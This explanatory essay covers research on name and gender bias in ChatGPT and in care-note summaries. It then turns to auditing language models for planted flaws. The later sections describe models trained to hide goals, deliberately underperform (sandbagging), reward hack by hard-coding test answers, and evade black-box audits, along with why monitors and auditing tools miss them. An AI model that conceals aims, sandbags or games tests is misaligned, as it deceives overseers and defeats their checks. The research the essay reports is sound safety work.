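ChatGPT often has a user's name, because people mention it or paste in a letter they have signed, and the program can store it for later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, examines whether the name affects the answers. "First-person" refers to the user, who is the one who may lose out here, unlike in résumé screening, where an applicant is judged on behalf of an employer.

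The researchers took requests from stored chats and had a model answer each one under different names, such as one more common among women and one more common among men. They used GPT-4o to assess whether the difference between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. They also had it describe recurring differences in wording, so they could study private chats without reading them. The study covered six OpenAI models, 66 kinds of task, two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and millions of interactions.

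OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, gives the example of a user asking for five simple projects for "ECE". The model suggested projects for early childhood education when the user was named Jessica, and for electrical and computer engineering when the user was named William. Both answers could be excellent, so a test of quality alone would miss the stereotype, even though a woman studying engineering would have to ask again.

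The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements by having people rate answers to public chats. The raters agreed with GPT-4o more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones, so the results for race are less reliable.

Answer quality did not differ significantly between names. GPT-4o found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. The rate was highest, above 2%, for stories written by GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model. Writing a story leaves more room for stereotypes than fixing a spreadsheet formula, because the model has to invent the characters and what they do.

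The researchers also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards answers judged to be good. The biases were 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards, so a rate of 1.2% would fall to between 0.1% and 0.4%. This is a large improvement, but it concerns names, which are the easiest cue to test. OpenAI acknowledges that other information in a chat probably matters too. Dialect may be one such cue, since Hofmann and colleagues found that training with human feedback did little to reduce prejudice against speakers of African American English.

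### Can a 90% grader measure a 0.1% rate?

Agreement of 90% is not enough to establish a rate of 0.1%. If 100 of 100,000 pairs contain a harmful stereotype, a grader that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the others adds 999 false positives. The measured rate would then be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

If a grader wrongly reports stereotypes against women as often as the reverse, subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false alarms. OpenAI describes the score in its later tests as a difference between male and female names, which should have this effect. But subtraction can't correct for a stereotype built into the grader. If GPT-4o also associates the name Jessica with projects for small children, it may not flag a response that does the same.

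### What one in a thousand adds up to

A rate that looks negligible in a study can describe a great many answers in a mass-market service. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and knows the user's name in a tenth of those chats. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number of affected answers is

$$10^9 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 = 100{,}000 \text{ a day}$$

or about 36 million a year. A regular user would probably meet one too. For somebody who makes ten requests a day under their own name, the chance of at least one affected answer in a year is

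$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3650} \approx 0.97$$

These calculations use a rate of 0.1%, which the study gives only as an upper limit. If the true rate were 0.01%, the chance would be 31%. The calculations also treat every request as equally risky. In practice, the affected answers would cluster among people who ask for stories and other open-ended writing, and somebody who only debugs code might never see one. The study's rate also describes pairs of answers, whereas a real user receives only one, which may be the unobjectionable one.

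The totals don't measure how much each answer matters, and a refused loan matters more than a bedtime story with a female nurse. Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found. A hiring program's output is close to a decision, but a user may copy, correct or ignore a chatbot's answer, and a stored chat rarely shows which. Many slightly stereotyped answers might also influence a person even if no single one would, and comparing answers in pairs cannot detect that.

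The study used real requests and commercially available models, but the researchers generated the answers for the test, which puts it near level 3. It doesn't reach level 4 because nobody measured a loss. The work that timed corrections to translations nearly reached that level.

Small rates also make it hard for outsiders to check the result. At a true rate of 0.1%, an auditor who collected 1,000 pairs would have a 37% chance of finding no harmful stereotypes. It would take about 3,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and far more to tell whether one model was better than another. OpenAI, which has the chats, studied its own product and used its own model as the grader. It had an interest in a low number, and it chose what counted as harmful. But it also published an unflattering figure for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning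 conference. Other researchers can copy the method, but not on the same private conversations.

OpenAI lists further limits. The study used mainly English chats and common US names, treated gender as binary and covered only text.

### Scores for the GPT-5 models

OpenAI has kept testing for name bias and publishes results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The current version of the test has more than 600 prompts. The user gives a name ("Hi, I'm Ashley"), the model greets them, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o again grades the differences. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists four scores, where lower is better:

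| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

These scores are around 1% when read as a proportion, ten times the overall rate from 2024. OpenAI chose prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had often given biased answers, so the difference does not mean that bias has grown tenfold. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as hard as normal traffic and divides the result by 10 as a rough correction. According to the card, the models should be less biased in typical use.

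The four scores are still comparable with each other, and they show no clear progress. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, and its score was within the margin of error for the two models in between. Even this comparison may make the newer models look better than they are, because a list of GPT-4o-mini's weak points won't include any weakness that appeared later.

OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6, still using GPT-4o as the grader. The test compares only male and female names, so it adds nothing to the 2024 results on race, where GPT-4o's judgments matched people's less closely.

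### Case notes in two versions

When an older person in England may need help with daily life, a social worker assesses them and describes their needs in writing. Care records can cover decades, and staff rarely have time to read everything, so software that summarizes them is attractive. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries depend on the person's gender.

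Rickman took descriptions of 200 to 500 words from the records of 3,046 older adults in one London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020. He removed notes that mentioned domestic violence and notes that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation and then wrote a second version of each note with the gender switched. Rickman kept only pairs whose versions had the same number of sentences and, not counting words like "man" and "woman", the same number of words in each sentence. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people's average age was 82.5.

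Four models summarised both versions: Google's T5 and Meta's BART from 2019, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 from 2024. Each model summarised each version under six length limits, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

The standard of fairness is that switching the gender should not change how likely any particular summary $s$ is for a given note $x$:

$$P(s \mid x, \text{woman}) = P(s \mid x, \text{man})$$

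The models' wording is partly random, so a difference between one pair of summaries proves little. Rickman compared totals across thousands of summaries for tone, topics mentioned and individual words used.

### Gemma's men were "unable" and its women managed

To measure tone, Rickman used programs that rate sentences as positive or negative. He tried three and rejected one because it rated the original notes differently when only the gender had changed. The other two both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men, and showed no significant difference for Llama 3. However, their scores hardly correlated (0.09), so tone is the weakest of the three measures. A more positive summary is also not necessarily better for the person, since leaving out a problem such as a fracture can make the tone more positive.

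The counts of words related to each topic are more informative:

| Topic | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men. Llama 3's counts were within about 1% of each other for every topic. Rickman tested the gaps with a chi-squared test. For $f$ words in women's summaries and $m$ in men's, the statistic for Gemma and physical health is

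$$\chi^2 = \frac{(m - f)^2}{m + f} = \frac{674^2}{29{,}456} \approx 15.4$$

The test statistic of 15.4 is well above the usual threshold of 3.84. But the test assumes that every word is independent evidence, and Gemma summarised each note six times, so the same diagnosis could count repeatedly. This makes the evidence for the topic gaps weaker than it would normally be at 15.4.

For individual words, Rickman added a second analysis that allowed for differences between notes, and counted a word only if it passed both tests. Many of Gemma's words did, and none of Llama 3's. These are some of Gemma's:

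| Word | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is common because Gemma often began a woman's summary by saying that the text described her care needs, whereas a man's summary said he had them. When a summary has a length limit, this opening also leaves less room for her conditions, which could explain some of the missing detail.

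Pairs of summaries from the same note show what the counts mean in practice:

| Gemma's summary of the man | Gemma's summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| In hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 | In hospital with "subsequent health complications" |
| A serious fall and a broken bone in the neck | Her "current situation" and healthcare needs |
| "Currently underweight" | "Ongoing issues" with eating too little |
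| A "complex medical history", poor mobility and no care package | Independent "despite her limitations" |

To check whether Gemma was inventing problems for men rather than omitting them for women, Rickman searched all the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that were not in the original notes. This error occurred in only 18 of about 1.6 million opportunities, and 11 of the 18 were in summaries of women. Most of the missing details had therefore been in the notes, and Gemma had left them out.

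Rickman picked these pairs because they illustrate the pattern, but the average difference between summaries of men and women is much milder than in these pairs. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the word "complex" occurred in at most 4.5% of those about men and 2.8% of those about women.

Rare differences can still matter to the person affected. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is too few to rule out chance. Rickman points out that a single such sentence could affect how a care worker treats somebody. Unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, a council might summarise too few notes for a statistical test to detect a difference that matters a great deal in one case.

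Finding no gender bias in Llama 3's summaries is good evidence that even a small model can avoid it. But Llama 3 had also rewritten the notes, so it was summarising its own prose, which may have made its summaries more consistent. Rickman also cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

Neither the ChatGPT study nor Rickman's traced a difference to its cause inside a model. Word counts show how Gemma's summaries differ, in terms a social worker could check, but not why Gemma writes about women this way. They also reveal patterns that appear only in totals across many pairs of summaries. A grader looking for stereotypes in one pair at a time might pass every pair that contrasts "unable to perform some daily activities" with "requires assistance", because both phrases look harmless.

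### From a summary to a person's care

Councils allocate care according to need, so Rickman argues that women could get less of it, or get it later, if summaries understate their needs. No one in the study read the summaries to make a decision, and this remains level 2 evidence. For a biased summary to cost a woman care, three things have to happen. The summary must leave out or soften something important, the worker must rely on it without checking the full record, and the omission must change what the council provides. If the shares are $s$, $r$ and $c$, the proportion of women affected is

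$$s \times r \times c$$

Multiplying invented shares of 5%, 50% and 10% gives 0.25%, or 25 women in every 10,000. Only the first share depends on the language model, and Rickman's word counts don't measure it directly because they don't show how often an omission was important.

The other two depend on how care workers behave. A social worker who visits a woman at home will see that she can't climb the stairs, whatever is in the summary. Rickman accepts that a visit should help but thinks it's optimistic to expect one to cancel the effect entirely. The summary may already have influenced how urgently the council arranged the visit. His concern is reasonable, because people in simulated hiring often followed biased recommendations, but a summary influences people less than a recommendation does.

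It is also unclear whether any council has used the models Rickman tested. He reports that care services in the UK and the US already use language models to summarise notes and conversation transcripts, but he does not connect Gemma or Llama 3 to a particular product. He ran small open versions on an ordinary graphics card because the confidential records could not leave a secure system. A commercial tool might use a larger model with its own instructions, and both of the 2024 models now have successors. The study shows that two models of similar size and age can differ sharply, so its result for Gemma does not establish how a council's current tool would behave.

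Research on medical uses gives some reason to run that test. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and counted 22 that found demographic bias. Their table lists four studies with no significant bias or only minimal bias, so 22 looks too high. They also warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. They cite a survey of AI tools that US regulators had approved to support clinical decisions, in which none came with an evaluation of whether its results were fair across patient groups.

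Rickman recommends that regulators require such measurements for language models in long-term care, and he has published his code. A council could run the same comparison on its own notes without seeing inside the model, but it would need its supplier's permission to submit the altered versions. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by randomly giving social workers either the man's or the woman's summary of the same note and asking how many hours of care the person needs. To show that women had lost care, they would need the council's records of hours granted to men and women with similar needs, from before and after it introduced the tool.

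## Tests of explanation methods on planted flaws

In most of the cases so far, researchers decided what to look for and then tested for it. Explanation methods helped repair some of the flaws they found, and a scanner recovered backdoor triggers that its users did not know. But people often want explanations to help them find problems nobody has thought of, and it is hard to test whether a method can do this using natural flaws. If the method finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model has no flaw or the method missed it.

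Researchers therefore plant flaws themselves. They train a model to behave in some unwanted way, give it to people or programs that don't know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. Such a model is known as a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Investigators might find the flaw just by chatting with the model, so what matters is how much a tool adds:

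$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{found} \mid \text{chat and tool}) - P(\text{found} \mid \text{chat only})$$

If investigators find the flaw 35% of the time when they only chat with the model and 45% of the time when they also use a tool, the tool's uplift is 10 percentage points.

### Planted words and saliency

In 2022, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcut words in the training data of text classifiers, so they knew which words a faithful explanation should rank highest. The saliency methods they tried gave very different results, and some popular ones did badly even on the simplest shortcuts.

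Such differences arise partly because the methods define importance differently. Besides methods that use gradients or delete words, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists methods that fit a simple model to imitate the classifier near one input, read the classifier's attention weights, or calculate Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over different combinations of the other words.

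Suppose a classifier has learned to call any review positive if it contains "zebra" or "quartz", and one review contains both. Deleting either word changes nothing, because the other is still there, so the deletion method gives both a score of 0. To get the Shapley values, imagine adding the two words one at a time. Whichever comes first changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, the value of each word is

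$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5$$

Neither calculation contains a mistake, but someone who used only deletion would conclude that the planted words didn't matter.

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas Adebayo and colleagues, also in 2022, studied whether explanations help users who don't know what flaw to suspect. The explanations they tested, mostly on images, were ineffective in that case, especially when the planted signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map that highlights the background doesn't show that the model is responding to the blur.

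Explanations can also be made misleading, and an unfaithful one can give people unjustified confidence in a model or hide how it fails.

### Teams looking for a hidden aim

In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden aim. The researchers had trained the model to give whatever answers a reward model would score highly, and then to conceal this aim. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate directions called features.

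The game showed that people can discover a hidden aim without knowing it in advance. But four teams and one model are too few to measure how much the tools that use the model's internals helped beyond the other techniques. The organisers also couldn't rerun the game with the same teams, because those teams now knew the answer.

A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), had a less encouraging result. One team examined ten models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and was unable to identify those models from their outputs alone. Sparse autoencoders and some other techniques looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The paper cautions that this is not strong evidence that the same techniques would have worked beforehand. An analyst who knows the answer can pick out the one relevant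 feature among thousands, which is the hard part of a real investigation.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

To compare tools properly, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and a third cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code.

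The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations that showed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised answers that did. With 14 behaviours, this gave 56 models.

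The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A batch of unfinished texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
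| A batch of chats in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A batch of answers whose first words are already written | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt itself | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted in the direction of honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

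The three best tools bypass the model's training in how an assistant should answer. For example, the model that praised Anthropic's staff behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary questions rarely revealed the flaw. When it had to write the user's messages, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs against models with the milder training. None of the tools based on internals helped identify this behaviour.

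These tools don't need the model's weights, but they need control over the raw text the model receives. An ordinary chatbot user doesn't have that control, so an outside auditor might be limited to the methods that scored around 35%.

Five of the tools used the model's internals: two that shifted activations, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into predicted words. When behaviours were planted with documents and the model had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When example conversations were used instead of documents, the tools made almost no difference. With the stricter training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with them than without, though differences this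 small may be chance.

The best tool also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they had trained the model on documents, having it continue unfinished texts succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because it wrote more documents like those in its training. For models trained on conversations and with the stricter method, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

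The scoring was generous in one way, because a successful run could include nine wrong guesses out of ten, and a developer would have to check them all. Every model also had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this. The success rates therefore don't show how often an agent would report a hidden aim in a model without one, which matters a great deal for an ordinary audit.

### Why a good clue may not help

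Tools often produced the right evidence without helping the agent find the planted flaw. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model cheated.

Agents also neglected some tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, they never used it. Other tools distracted them. For example, shifting a model's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

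Explanation methods also had some successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With the milder training and documents, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat, 8 using features about AI governance, and 14 using activation oracles. Supporters of explanation methods hope for results like these, where a clue from inside the model leads to a question nobody had thought to ask. But two of the tools that don't use internals did slightly better, with 15 of 16 each.

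More capable agents may use clues better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the study came out. But that would help with all the tools, so those based on model internals wouldn't necessarily overtake the others.

Some flaws are so narrow that auditors may need to know almost everything about them in advance to detect them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favoured a particular party under certain conditions. Five fixed questioning techniques detected none of them, even when the auditors knew those conditions. Detection rose modestly once the auditors also knew whom the models favoured. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difficulty with images. The auditors did not use the models' internals in these tests, so the results show a need for better tools but not that explanation methods can meet it.

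### Checking a translation of activations

In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one language model, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a description in ordinary sentences, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt version close to the original:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) \;\rightarrow\; R(V(h)) \approx h$$

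If the second model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain a good deal of information about it. Investigating agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives on a model with a planted flaw. They could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which outsiders rarely have.

However, a description can pass this check and still include false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the check shows only that the description as a whole contains enough to rebuild the activation. For example, a description might read "a nurse is asking about a dose of insulin, and the question may be a test". If the activation mostly reflects insulin and doses, the second model might rebuild it well even if the part about a test, which an auditor would care about most, matches nothing in the activation.

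Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the descriptions on tasks like those an auditor would face, such as telling whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had silently made something up. They improved the results on these tasks by changing the method in several ways, including letting it use several layers at once and reducing the number of false claims. All their measures improved early in training, but some of the auditing results could get worse with longer training, so a developer can't assume that more training will make the descriptions more trustworthy.

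### How the flaw got in

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on a small set of examples about one subject. This can leave obvious traces because the added examples are so different from the rest of the training data.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk with activation oracles and three other tools.

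The most realistic method was to change part of the data on preferred and rejected answers that OLMo 2's developers had used to train it, then repeat that stage of training. Other models, called "students", learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a "teacher" model. The table shows how often activation oracles identified the quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
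| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, quirk mixed into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Student of a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher trained on preferred and rejected answers | 5.6% |

On average, the oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students, less than half the rate for directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this is because students learn the quirk only from their teacher's ordinary answers, which lack the unnatural style of the original training examples. In other models, the tools may therefore be partly detecting that style. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should also make a quirk harder to find, had no consistent effect.

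Still, tools that use internals had some success in these tests. The prompts had nothing to do with cakes, food or submarines, and for most of the models, an investigator that read only the answers learned almost nothing about the quirk. Activation oracles could sometimes identify it anyway. But the best results came from comparing a model with an otherwise similar one without the quirk, and the developer of a new model often has no such version.

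These models all had only about a billion weights, and larger ones might give different results. But the experiment shows that a single success rate is weak evidence of how well a tool works unless the flaws were planted in several ways.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on natural behaviour rather than planted flaws. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chats. An AI investigator picked out unexpected answers, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them.

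In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program with a random-number function. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", and the model said that with inputs of 10 and 2 it would return numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had led it to misinterpret the arithmetic.

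This search is a paired test that doesn't need a human-written list of suspected causes. It is much like the test that found hidden influences on loan decisions. The search found thousands of unexpected behaviours and likely causes without using the models' internals. A full investigation cost $1 to $2.

The researchers then used the results to test explanation methods. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. Opus sometimes worked from the conversation alone and sometimes also had one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws.

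None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models examined. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools, without success.

The tools' output sometimes led Opus to the right answer, but about as often it was misleading or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not that this part caused the behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's description included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

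Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with planted flaws. If researchers train a model to give clues about a secret word without saying it, an auditor can find the word by looking for concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the conversation. This doesn't work with the random numbers, because the words "max" and "min" are in the prompt and any model given that prompt would represent them. The auditor needs to know what the model did with those words, and current tools seldom show that.

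### Do the results carry over to natural flaws?

Planted flaws are useful partly because nothing else provides a known answer. If a tool can't find an obvious planted flaw, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtle natural one, so the tests can at least rule out bad tools. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones in some ways. The *AuditBench* models were trained to hide their behaviour, whereas a hiring model that favours certain names has had no such training.

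The negative result on natural behaviour also has limits. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours whose causes an investigator can find without an explanation method, by editing the prompt. They also didn't let the tools change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. This excluded methods such as the edit that reduced bias in hiring decisions. Explanation methods may be more useful when editing the prompt can't settle the question, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

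Some evidence of this comes from real models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in its activations that it had recognised that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. They supported the finding with other methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that classifiers reading a model's activations can detect when it is earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The researchers already knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for, so the result is better evidence for monitoring a known problem than for discovering a new one.

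Some researchers accept that the tools make mistakes but value them as a source of ideas to check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases from Anthropic in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone, which weakens the claim that these discoveries required access to the model's internals. However, there may be many plausible guesses, and a tool that points to the right one could still save time.

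On balance, success on planted flaws is weak evidence that a tool will find natural ones. The same tools helped with planted flaws but failed with natural ones, and the difference between planting methods may explain why. The results on natural behaviour come from one study, so a better tool could quickly change this conclusion.

None of these tests covers the biases in decisions about people seen in earlier cases. The planted behaviours included flattery and a fondness for submarines, but not a preference for one race or religion. The test on natural behaviour would also have missed most such preferences. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher for people from minority religions, a difference that test would count as no change. A bias that small might be hard to see in any single conversation, but it affects many people when a bank handles thousands of applications.

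Developers are using these tools despite the uncertainty. In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that the company uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as attacks by its models on real computer systems, often to find out what in the situation led the model to act as it did. Lindsey also sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly, because models' written reasoning may become less informative.

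A monitor that often misses things can still be useful if the developer has other safeguards and knows roughly how often the monitor fails. At present, that failure rate is hard to know. According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.
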